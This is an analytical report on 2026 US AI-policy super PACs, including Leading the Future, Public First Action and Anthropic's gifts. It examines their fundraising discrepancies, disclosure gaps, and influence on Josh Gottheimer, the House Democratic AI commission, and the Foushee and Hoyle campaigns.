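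NOTUS wrote that Leading the Future had given $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and the nonprofit Build American AI, but the 2025 filing doesn't account for a $5 million payment to Build American AI. The filing shows $10 million in contributions to other political committees, which covers the two super PACs, and only about $1 million in all other payments. If Build American AI did receive $5 million, the money must have come from somewhere else.

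### Why the announced total was $140 million

In mid-April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. By then, donors had given $75.1 million to the lead super PAC and $750,000 directly to Think Big and American Mission. About $64 million of the announced total therefore does not appear in the three committees' federal filings.

Some of the gap was money that donors had promised but not paid. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February the group told The New York Times that the second half was expected in the first quarter, but it had not arrived when the quarter ended.

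Another part was probably in accounts that do not report to the FEC. The group said that its whole operation, including nonprofits, had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, of which the three super PACs had about $50 million. If the claim was accurate, the other $20 million was elsewhere, most likely in Build American AI. State committees such as American Mission Florida can also raise their own money, which they report to state authorities.

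The group's own numbers for 2025 suggest that the $125 million it said it had raised probably included about $50 million in unpaid pledges. It said it had $70 million left, so $55 million had either gone out or never come in. The super PACs had spent less than $1.5 million. Build American AI would have had to spend more than $50 million in a few months to account for the rest, and the advertising campaign it had announced was for at least $10 million. The unpaid pledges may have been the Brockmans' second $25 million and the $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz paid in February. This last part is a guess, because the filings don't show when Andreessen and Horowitz promised their second payment.

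The guess would also explain why two figures circulated for the first quarter. Leading the Future said it had raised $15 million, which took its total from $125 million to $140 million, according to a CNBC report relayed by Benzinga, but its filing shows $25 million. If the group had already counted the $25 million as a pledge in 2025, the $15 million was separate, new money that went to the nonprofit or a state account. Or $10 million of the investors' payment may have been an old pledge and the other $15 million new. The Tech Oversight Project noticed the mismatch on the day of the filing and could not tell whether the donation met an earlier commitment or added to it.

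The Brockmans never made their second payment. In June, Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. Employees had criticized the first donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Ten days before his message, OpenAI had published a statement saying that no outside political group represented its views. The New York Times reported the reversal on September 30. Leading the Future and a representative of the Brockmans declined to comment.

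If the $140 million still included that pledge, the network had raised at most $115 million. The higher figure remained in use for months. In August, before the reversal was public, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) described Leading the Future as a $140 million network. The press had also used the earlier figure, $125 million, in a different sense. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend that amount in 2026. By December the network had reported $37.6 million in independent expenditures.

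### Counting the same money twice

A dollar that Andreessen gives to Leading the Future can appear in public records three times: as his contribution to Leading the Future, as Leading the Future's contribution to Think Big, and as Think Big's payment for an ad. For this reason, White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that her totals for contributions, committee funds and election spending "aren't additive."

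By the end of June, Leading the Future had sent $40 million to Think Big and American Mission. Adding up everything the three committees had received would count that money twice and give a total of about $116 million, although donors had contributed less than $76 million.

Citation Needed, also White's project, puts the network's combined fundraising at $80.8 million. That includes $5.5 million for Think Big, of which $5 million appears to be the 2025 transfer from Leading the Future, counted a second time. Without the transfer, the total is $75.9 million. The same page lists the network's remaining cash as $0, which can't be right given the balances in the network's filings. Transformer's figure for Leading the Future alone is $75.54 million, slightly more than Citation Needed's $75.1 million, because it includes the interest.

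Totals for the whole industry need similar care because they often combine groups that oppose each other. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. The donors it names include both Anthropic and the Brockmans, whose money went to opposing networks, although the watchdog presents the giving as an effort by a small group of donors to elect candidates who share their preferences. The total is a better measure of how much the industry gave to political groups than of support for any one policy.

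### Public First's large claims and small balances

Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash in April, according to Brad Carson, one of its leaders. On June 30 the nonprofit announced that it had raised over $80 million in total. Neither figure comes from a filing, and only the second includes money already spent.

The network's three super PACs do have to report, and they held very little. Leading the Future's balance is included for comparison.

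| Committee | Cash at end of March 2026 | Cash at end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | about $1 million | about $1.3 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | about $1.3 million | nearly $315,000 |
| Public First PAC | just under $500,000 | about $494,000 |
| Leading the Future | $51.1 million | $31.5 million |

The super PACs' balances are small and greatly understate what the network could spend, because the nonprofit keeps the reserves and sends the PACs money when they need it. Between April and June, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Much of the PAC's spending that spring went to support Alex Bores in New York, and it ended June with only $1.3 million.

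Axios concluded from the same filings that groups focused on AI safety were "far behind industry fundraising." This was true of the super PACs but probably not of the networks as a whole. Public First Action's $80 million, if accurate, was slightly more than all the donations in the Leading the Future network's federal filings, but well below the $140 million that Leading the Future had announced. A fair comparison would require the accounts of both nonprofits, which are not public.

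The super PACs' named donors were mostly people who work in AI. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, more than $2 million of it from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million in May. Public First PAC then sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so adding the two groups' receipts would again count the same money twice.

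Most of the nonprofit's donors are unknown. Anthropic had given it $20 million by the end of June, a quarter of the announced total. One or more undisclosed donors gave another $20 million in the ten days before the announcement, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that none of it was from Anthropic. Public First's leaders attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation.

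### Anthropic's gifts and their condition

Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, of $20 million, on February 12. It wrote that the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. The announcement did not bar using the money in elections. Bloomberg Government described the gift in its headline that day as money for candidates.

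The company was much more explicit in July, when it gave another $20 million and stated that both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026). By then Public First's super PACs had spent heavily in the Manhattan primary. The condition may have applied from the beginning, as the July statement implies, but the February announcement doesn't confirm it.

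Public First Action could easily have honored the condition by paying for campaigns only with money from donors other than Anthropic. By June 30 it had raised about $60 million from those donors, six times what it gave Jobs and Democracy PAC that quarter.

That is also why the condition may have had little effect. Suppose the group had $40 million from other donors and planned to spend $20 million on education and $20 million on elections. A restricted gift of $20 million could pay for all the education, freeing the group to spend the other $20 million on elections. The gift would then have doubled the campaign budget even though none of Anthropic's money paid for campaign ads. The condition makes a difference only if the restricted money exceeds what the group would otherwise have spent on education and policy. That is possible with $40 million in restricted money after July, but outsiders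 can't tell without seeing the group's budget.

Even restricted money could help the nonprofit do more campaigning, because tax law doesn't allow election work to be its primary activity. If "primary" means more than half of its spending, as many groups assume, every dollar it spends on education lets it spend almost another dollar on campaigning.

What counts as influencing an election also matters. The Gottheimer ad can be described as education, but Public First's ads about Byron Donalds are harder to describe that way, because he was running for governor of Florida and the ads praised his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Neither of Anthropic's announcements explains who decides such cases or how the group keeps the money separate.

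The condition does not apply to personal donations by Anthropic's executives and staff. Amodei's $1 million went to Public First's super PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted. His gift tied Anthropic's leadership more closely to the network's campaigns than the company's restricted $40 million did. It is also public, unlike most of the nonprofit's funding.

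### From the summer to the election

Leading the Future received no new donations after February. In the second quarter it moved another $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, and its balance fell from $51.1 million to $31.5 million. It again reported no contributions in the third quarter, according to the October filings (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

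Accounts differ on how much the network had left that month. Hashim and Irwin wrote that it had over $20 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, says he put the figure at $34 million. The higher figure is easier to reconcile with the filings, because donors had given nearly $76 million and the network had reported only $28.4 million in spending on races by mid-October. Overheads and money for state campaigns could explain the remaining gap.

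The group had at least $20 million three weeks before the election, so it was not short of money, and it chose to spend only modestly on the general election. Hashim described it as in "dire straits," and the loss of donors was certainly serious. In addition to the Brockmans' reversal, a spokesman for Conway had been quoted as saying that Conway regretted giving at all. But the group was more likely to have difficulty after the election, when it would need donors for 2028.

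The network also added a committee, Building the Future, late in the campaign. It supports candidates who favor data centers and reported raising nothing through September 30. According to Transformer, by December 1 it had spent $2.51 million, all of it to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The money must have reached the committee in October or later, so voters couldn't learn from the September filing whether it came from a donor or from another part of the network.

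On the other side, Anthropic's second gift would have brought Public First Action's total to at least $100 million, if its June figure was accurate. In October the network gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian who has long worked on AI safety laws.

Newer committees that favor regulation were also raising money. Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives started in June, had nearly $400,000 at the end of that month. OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for it, and in October the group announced $1.65 million in new donations. Its backers include current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. It spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Another new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

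### Meta's committees and Innovation Council Action

Federal filings also miss most of Meta's spending, because the company concentrated on state elections. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas, according to New York Times reporting that Jenkins cites. Meta and Google together also created California Leads, a $10 million committee for that state's legislative races. Neither company responded to Jenkins. If Meta spent the full $65 million, that would be more than either of the two main networks' super PACs reported spending on congressional races. A company worried about state AI laws can pay to elect friendly state legislators instead of waiting for Congress to override those laws. Innovation Council Action, the pro-Trump group backed by David Sacks, looked much less substantial in April. The Tech Oversight Project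 found that the group's super PAC had started in late March with no money and had spent nothing. The group may still have had money elsewhere, because its nonprofit arm has looser reporting requirements.

### Donors and vendors the filings leave out

The industry's super PACs disclosed more about the sources of their money than those of Public First Action, a group that campaigns for transparency in AI. Think Big's filings show that most of its money came from Leading the Future, whose own filings list Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans as donors. Jobs and Democracy PAC got much of its money from Public First Action, which does not name its donors, so voters often can't trace the funding for the PAC's ads any further.

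Leading the Future's advantage does not extend to its nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors either. For issue ads that run well before an election, the nonprofit may have to file only an annual report with the tax authorities showing the total it raised, according to NOTUS.

The filings can also obscure who received the money. On May 5, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had reported paying 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

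Both companies were registered on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that they are Delaware companies that gave mail centers as their official locations. Campaign Legal Center argues that such companies could not have provided the wide range of services listed in the filings, so the super PACs had to name the subcontractors who did the work.

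This is strong circumstantial evidence, though it doesn't identify any hidden supplier. A real advertising agency can also receive most of a committee's money and subcontract much of the work. The legal question is whether these two companies did anything besides pass the money on. Campaign Legal Center suggests a plausible motive, which is that consultants who normally work for one party may not want politicians to know they also work for a bipartisan network, especially an unpopular one. The center filed similar complaints that spring against a super PAC called Lead Left and a Republican candidate in Texas, so the alleged practice is not limited to AI groups.

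The network did not visibly change its behavior after the complaint. By late October it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, roughly three times the amount in the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. The Tech Oversight Project had accused Leading the Future itself in April of concealing its communications and strategy consultants by paying them through a company called Prusik Partners.

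Online promotion is even harder to trace. Citation Needed describes Build American AI as running issue campaigns and "grassroots" organizing that present the industry's agenda as having broad public support. FEC filings don't show how much of that support the nonprofit pays for. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast in May that disclosure of political payments to influencers "should be a bare minimum" and that a functioning FEC might demand it, but that nobody was making sure it happened.

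## Gottheimer's record on AI and the House Democratic AI commission

Both networks had reason to court Gottheimer because he co-chairs the panel preparing House Democrats' AI policy and had not ruled out a federal law that overrides state ones. Leading the Future could hope he would support a single national standard, and Public First that he would insist on a strict one. He is also the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee on the National Security Agency and cyber issues, where the hacking abilities of new AI models are a direct concern. Several of his AI bills have Republican partners, and a national AI law would probably need votes from both parties.

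### The commission

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on December 9, 2025. According to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), he chose Gottheimer, Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, joined them ex officio.

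Beyond these five, Jeffries invited every House Democrat to take part. He promised "key roles" to those who had served on an earlier bipartisan AI task force, which he accused Republicans of abandoning.

The commission is a party body, not a House committee, so it cannot send a bill to the floor. *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released by Gottheimer's office, lists three tasks: helping to write the party's AI agenda, educating other Democrats about the technology, and holding regular briefings with industry, academics and civil society groups. The commission can influence legislation only through Jeffries and the committees, so its ex officio members matter more than their titles suggest.

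The co-chairs spent the first half of 2026 mostly listening. They were due to hold their first meeting with Jeffries in the second week of January (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission*, 2026). In March, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) wrote to the co-chairs about the policy framework they were developing. In the spring, they spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area, visiting Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and meeting researchers, students and educators (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area*, 2026).

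Lieu said in June that the commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won the House. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) also quoted him as saying that the commission "only speaks for itself," not for the party's leaders or other members. Two months later, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized the party for not yet setting out its vision for AI. The commission does not appear to have published its framework by early December. Its clearest public position remains a short statement from June rejecting another member's bill.

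The election made the missing plan more important. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and House Democrats have nominated Jeffries for speaker, as Mesa reported in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (2026). A committee's senior minority member usually becomes chair when their party wins control, so Pallone and Lofgren could soon be able to move bills themselves.

The commission will have competition from Senate Democrats. In November, they were debating how to establish AI guardrails quickly in the next Congress, and one senator wanted a select committee for that purpose, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

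### Objections to the co-chairs

Critics attacked Jeffries' choices as soon as he announced them. *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) reported that Gottheimer held as much as tens of millions of dollars in stock in technology giants that were pushing to stop states from regulating AI. The estimate is imprecise because members of Congress disclose their assets in broad ranges. Three days later, The American Prospect (2025) argued that the commission's real purpose was "reconciliation with the Silicon Valley oligarchs" who had backed Trump in 2024.

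In January a group of advocacy organizations took the complaint to Jeffries. Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) noted that Gottheimer had worked for Microsoft and argued that he and Foushee had already taken positions that "concede to the AI industry's wishlist." It also criticized Lieu for cautioning against quick regulation. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) linked the dispute to a wider choice facing the party: whether to run a populist campaign against technology billionaires and data centers or take a friendlier approach to innovation.

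Many other members of Congress own such stock. By September the investigative site Sludge had counted 105 members, about one in five, with household investments in AI companies or in the businesses that supply their infrastructure, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026). Gottheimer's holdings are still a good reason to watch his votes. They gave him a personal interest in the industry's success before either network took notice of him, and that interest could be worth far more than any campaign help he has received. On state AI laws, though, his 2026 statements did not match what Shaw and Moore reported those companies wanted.

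### His record before the February ad

By the end of 2025, Gottheimer had helped lead four AI bills that his office listed when he joined the commission. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would set up "Innovation Labs" at financial regulators to test AI projects. The Liquid Cooling for AI Act supports technology that makes data centers more efficient. The other two concern security. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act is meant to protect American AI from foreign threats, and the GUARD Act would place a new AI institute at one of the senior military colleges. As his office describes them, none of the four would restrict what AI companies may build or release.

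Gottheimer's votes are weak evidence of his position on state AI laws. In May 2025 he voted against the House budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium, but so did every other Democrat who voted, and the bill was mainly about taxes and health care.

The best evidence of Gottheimer's thinking that year is his remark about "appropriate carveouts" for states. It is weak evidence, because Quartz quoted only those two words and gave no date or occasion. But a carveout is an exception, so the phrase suggests that he already expected a federal law that would override some state rules and wanted to limit its reach.

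Gottheimer's remark does not show which state laws he would exempt from preemption. If he exempted only laws on scams and child safety, preemption would still free the largest developers from state safety duties. Broader exemptions would leave those companies much less to gain. His remark is consistent with either approach, which helps explain why both networks could see him as a possible ally.

Gottheimer's statement on joining the commission was equally noncommittal. He wanted to put "the right policies and guardrails in place" and keep the United States ahead in jobs and innovation, but he did not mention state law. Pallone was more definite in the same announcement, rejecting "blanket moratoriums" and saying he wanted Congress to learn from what states and cities had done.

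On February 13, 2026, Gottheimer introduced the *AI Workforce Training Act* with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would create a tax credit for training workers in AI, and the House referred it to the Ways and Means Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). FedScoop (2026) reported that it would also have federal agencies promote the credit so that companies use it.

Gottheimer announced the bill on February 18. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes it as a way to help workers and businesses prepare for rapid change. Public First's ad, on a different subject, began running five days later. The bill would subsidize employers and put no duties on AI developers, so neither network had an obvious reason to oppose it.

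### The preemption proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, less than four weeks after the ad first ran, the White House released recommendations that would override many state AI laws. Gottheimer criticized them that day, writing that preemption made sense only if federal law replaced state protections with a standard that was "truly comprehensive and protects Americans," according to his office. He added that voluntary standards "won't do the trick" and called for strong accountability for AI companies.

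This condition differs a little from the carveouts of 2025. Carveouts leave some state laws in place, but in March Gottheimer accepted that a strong enough federal law could replace the states' laws. That is close to Carson's position, and Leading the Future could accept it too, depending on how strict the federal law was.

Senator Blackburn's bill, which the Public First network had advertised in Tennessee, would preempt state law more narrowly. Gottheimer does not appear to have taken a public position on it.

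On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most developed House proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

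Gottheimer, Lieu and Foushee rejected the draft on the day it appeared. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they could not support it "as it currently stands." They did not say whether they objected to the three-year ban, weak duties on developers, or both, but they noted that many of the groups they had consulted also opposed the draft. The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to its preemption of state laws.

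The rejection of the June draft went further than Public First had asked in its ad, which was about AI scams. The draft would have barred state laws on how companies develop models, but it probably would have left state laws against AI scams in place, so a congressman who cared only about scams could have supported it.

A Senate proposal followed in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let Washington block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Gottheimer has taken no known position on it. Its federal duties appear much closer to what he has asked for than those in the White House plan, so if he opposed it too, his objection to preemption would look broader than he has described.

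None of these proposals appears to have become law. Congress recessed in September until after the midterms without passing AI legislation. The Great American AI Act also lacked full Republican support. Scalise, the House Republican leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for an AI bill rather than to Obernolte. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only a bipartisan compromise could override state laws. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so the new one has to start again in January.

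Because these were recommendations and drafts, Gottheimer's position on them is known from statements, not votes. The children's online safety bill that Lieu mentioned to CNBC in July is a partial exception, since many Democrats had backed it. But it set a federal minimum for only one subject, so little could be inferred from it about Gottheimer's view of a general AI law.

### Before and after the ad and the endorsement

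Gottheimer's statements became more specific during 2026 and moved toward stricter regulation. In 2025 he wanted exceptions for states. In March 2026, after the ad and before the endorsement, he wanted a comprehensive federal standard and rejected voluntary rules.

On June 2, about two months after Leading the Future endorsed him, Gottheimer responded to an order President Trump had just signed setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced AI models. He said that before publicly releasing models with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to create bioweapons, developers must share them with the government and critical infrastructure operators. "While this process can't be bureaucratic, it shouldn't be optional," he said in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). Two days later he rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft, and in August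 he again called for mandatory rules.

He had already dismissed voluntary standards in March, so after the endorsement he was only applying the same principle to a new case. He also remained interested in the industry's growth, promising in the June statement to "boost American AI innovation," much as he had in December.

Nothing in this record suggests that Leading the Future softened Gottheimer's position. The case that he moved toward Public First is somewhat stronger, because his clearest statement on state laws came soon after the group's ad. But the White House released its plan the same day as his statement, and as co-chair of his party's AI commission he would have had to respond to it with or without an ad. Events also gave him new reasons for concern. In June he cited Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, an AI model with powerful hacking abilities, and praised the kind of cooperation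 with government that had followed. Anthropic is Public First's best-known donor, but Gottheimer's seat on the cyber subcommittee gave him a separate reason to pay attention to the model.

Even if Gottheimer's positions matched those of one network exactly, that would be weak evidence of influence, because both networks choose whom to support. If a group endorsed ten members of Congress who already wanted a national AI standard, and all ten later voted for one, the group could claim ten victories without having changed any votes.

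A change of position would be stronger evidence of a group's influence if it came after the group's support, moved toward the group's view, and did not also occur among similar members whom the group had ignored. The last condition is hard to test with Gottheimer's colleagues. Lieu and Foushee signed the same statement in June, but an AI super PAC had supported Foushee in her primary, and The Lever, an investigative newsroom, later reported AI industry support for every leader of the commission.

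Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia is a better comparison because Leading the Future endorsed him and Gottheimer at the same time. Subramanyam joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft that Gottheimer rejected, the news syndicate ArcaMax reported. An endorsement therefore did not commit a member to one side of the year's main preemption bill. It is possible that the group endorsed both men knowing they would disagree about it.

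The lack of visible change does not rule out influence. Without the attention of two wealthy networks, Gottheimer might have introduced his own bill to make pre-release sharing mandatory, or opposed preemption outright, but outsiders can't observe the bills he decided not to write. Influence could also affect the private drafting of the commission's framework, where a small exception for developers would attract less notice than a public reversal. His vote on a bill combining strict federal duties with broad preemption would reveal more than any of his statements have so far.

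### The Lever's investigation

In *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, Goldstein (2026) reviewed campaign finance records from the current election cycle for The Lever. He counted the support that the commission's leaders had received from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. He treated the commission as a panel of five, made up of the three co-chairs, Lofgren and Pallone.

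Goldstein found that these Democrats had received "outsized financial support" from such sources. The spending seemed to him intended to shape the party's response to AI, particularly if Democrats won a majority. The investigation appeared in mid-September, shortly after Jeffries had cited the commission on ABC as proof that his party was taking AI's dangers seriously. He said the commission would produce "an aggressive framework" so that Congress could act.

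The inference about motive is plausible. Donors who care about AI law have an obvious reason to support the people drafting a party's AI policy, and access to such people is also the best explanation for Leading the Future's April endorsements. But donors had other reasons to support the five. Lieu is vice chair of the House Democrats, and Pallone and Lofgren are senior members of important committees. Lofgren also represents part of Silicon Valley and was among the top recipients of technology money before the commission existed. Members in such positions would probably receive more industry money than the average Democrat even without the commission. It would be fairer to compare them with other party leaders and senior committee members.

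The election cycle began in January 2025, eleven months before Jeffries created the commission. Donors who gave during those months cannot have meant to influence a panel that did not yet exist, although they may have wanted influence over AI policy in general. Contributions made after December 9 are better evidence for Goldstein's view.

How much of Gottheimer's support counts as "AI-linked" also depends on how the term is defined. His reported outside support came from the crypto industry, and his direct contributions from technology investors came partly from companies with interests in both crypto and AI. Andreessen Horowitz's gifts can fairly be included if the firm is counted as an AI investor, but that doesn't make all of the money a payment for AI policy.

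Goldstein's evidence concerns who supported the commission's leaders and does not establish that the money changed their decisions. In June the co-chairs had rejected a bill that would have exempted AI developers for three years from state laws on building models, citing their work with labor, academia and civil society groups as well as industry. Leading the Future wants uniform national rules, so the rejection is some evidence that industry money had not already captured the commission. That evidence is weaker because the co-chairs did not explain which parts of the bill they opposed.

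## Valerie Foushee and Val Hoyle: Democrats criticised for AI super PAC support

Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission with Gottheimer, got far more help from an AI super PAC network than he did, and her opponent, Durham County commissioner Nida Allam, made an issue of it. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's super PAC for Democrats, spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee shortly before the March 3 primary in North Carolina's 4th district. Two months later, Leading the Future endorsed Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, who distanced herself from the group and then mostly reversed that position.

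### Foushee's primary in North Carolina

The district includes Durham and Chapel Hill and is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it. Foushee had beaten Allam there in 2022. This time Allam led in outside money until late February. American Priorities, a super PAC that tries to counter pro-Israel spending, had spent $550,000, and other progressive groups had added nearly half a million, Dayen (2026) reported in The American Prospect. Jobs and Democracy PAC then disclosed about $270,000 in ads over one weekend, and larger sums followed. Its total was almost three times what Foushee's campaign had raised by February 11, based on figures in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

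None of the ads mentioned AI. According to Andrabi's *AI Is the New AIPAC* (2026), they presented Foushee as a fighter against Trump and ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Andrabi is the spokesman for Justice Democrats, a progressive group that backed Allam, but his description fits what Koltai found in much of the two networks' advertising.

The ads also left out the candidates' clearest disagreement about AI, which was over data centers. Allam supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium on building them, and Foushee did not. The question mattered locally because developers wanted to build a large data center near Apex. Foushee did not support that project but said local leaders should decide.

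Allam attacked the spending within days. At a press conference in Apex, she said the companies were "so concerned with cleaning up their image" that they had involved themselves in the race. But nobody knew which technology company would use the Apex site, so she had no evidence that Anthropic or any other Public First donor had a stake in it. Her last ad somewhat overstated the total when it warned of "nearly $2 million" in advertising from AI-backed super PACs. It also tied the money to the American attack on Iran, in which the military had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude, according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026).

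Allam conceded the day after the vote, writing that the AI lobby had "just bought its first seat in Congress." This ignored that Foushee's support came from the network that campaigns for stricter rules. Dayen made a narrower criticism that applies to either network. Public First was also running ads about Gottheimer, so two of the commission's three co-chairs were benefiting from a group that a leading AI company had helped to fund. He saw "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest" in this.

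Before the primary, Foushee said that contributions did not influence her work in Congress. After winning, she thanked voters for rejecting "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups" and listed regulating AI and overturning *Citizens United* among her priorities.

Her largest supporter was an out-of-state group too. The local newspaper INDY Week pointed out that both candidates had promised to reform campaign finance while benefiting from unlimited outside spending. Foushee had criticized Allam over support from Leaders We Deserve, a group that had taken money from a billionaire technology investor. The newspaper calls the investor Roy Conway, but he is presumably Ron Conway, who donated to Think Big.

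### What the narrow margin means

NOTUS reported Foushee's margin as 1,200 votes, while The Intercept, two days after the vote, reported just over 1,000, or one percentage point. Both are early, uncertified press counts, but either margin was narrow enough for Allam to request a recount.

If the margin was 1,200 votes, a switch of slightly more than 600 voters from Foushee to Allam would have changed the result. That is about one voter in 200, and $1.6 million in advertising could plausibly have persuaded that many people. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, called such a sum "a huge help."

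But the race was so close that almost any influence could have decided it. Article One PAC, a group with no known interest in AI, spent $600,000 to support Foushee (Moore, 2026, *AIPAC Donor-Tied Group Drops Six Figures for Foushee*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, declined to endorse Allam. American Priorities eventually spent nearly $1 million for Allam, and without that money Foushee might have won comfortably.

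A comparison with the 2022 race suggests that outside money mattered. Outside groups spent just over $3.8 million in 2022, about 90 percent of it for Foushee. In 2026 they spent at least $4.4 million, and her two largest supporters accounted for only about half. Her advantage in outside money shrank, and her lead over Allam was much smaller than her winning margin in 2022. But opinion among Democrats on Israel and AI also shifted between the two races, so the comparison can't show how much of the change was due to money.

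The timing of votes offers a little evidence against Allam's claim. Foushee did far better in early and mail ballots, some of which were probably cast before most of the ads ran. Allam pulled ahead among in-person voters in Wake County, where the Apex data center was proposed. If the ads had swung the race, Foushee might have done better among late deciders. The evidence is weak because people who vote early differ from those who wait. But it suggests that the spending may have lost Foushee some votes by giving Allam something to campaign against, which would make its net effect smaller than the ads alone would imply.

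A mid-February Public Policy Polling survey of the district, covering both the race and AI, might have helped settle the matter, but the results were not public when Dayen wrote.

### Hoyle's endorsement in Oregon

Hoyle represents Eugene and part of the Oregon coast. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* describes her seat as safe for Democrats. She faced two challengers in the May 19 primary, including Melissa Bird, who had criticized her for accepting corporate PAC money. Think Big disclosed $275,555 in spending for Hoyle on the day news of Leading the Future's endorsement appeared. The total reached $292,419.

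When Transformer first asked about the endorsement, Hoyle said that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people." Her spokesman, Edward Walrod, said she had neither sought the endorsement nor known about it until the group published it. In 2025, Leading the Future had supported an attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Hoyle called "outrageous" and "government overreach."

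Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment. Shortly afterward, Hoyle's office sent a different statement, in which she refused to "ignore industry and deny workers a seat at the table." Her office revised the statement several more times. In the last version, Hoyle said the group had endorsed her because it was trying "to build a broader coalition around AI regulation," and she called for clear federal rules.

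This was close to the explanation Vlasto had given Axios. Nobody has reported that someone from Leading the Future called Hoyle's office between her two answers, though it is natural to suspect it. She may just have decided that her first answer sounded more hostile than she intended.

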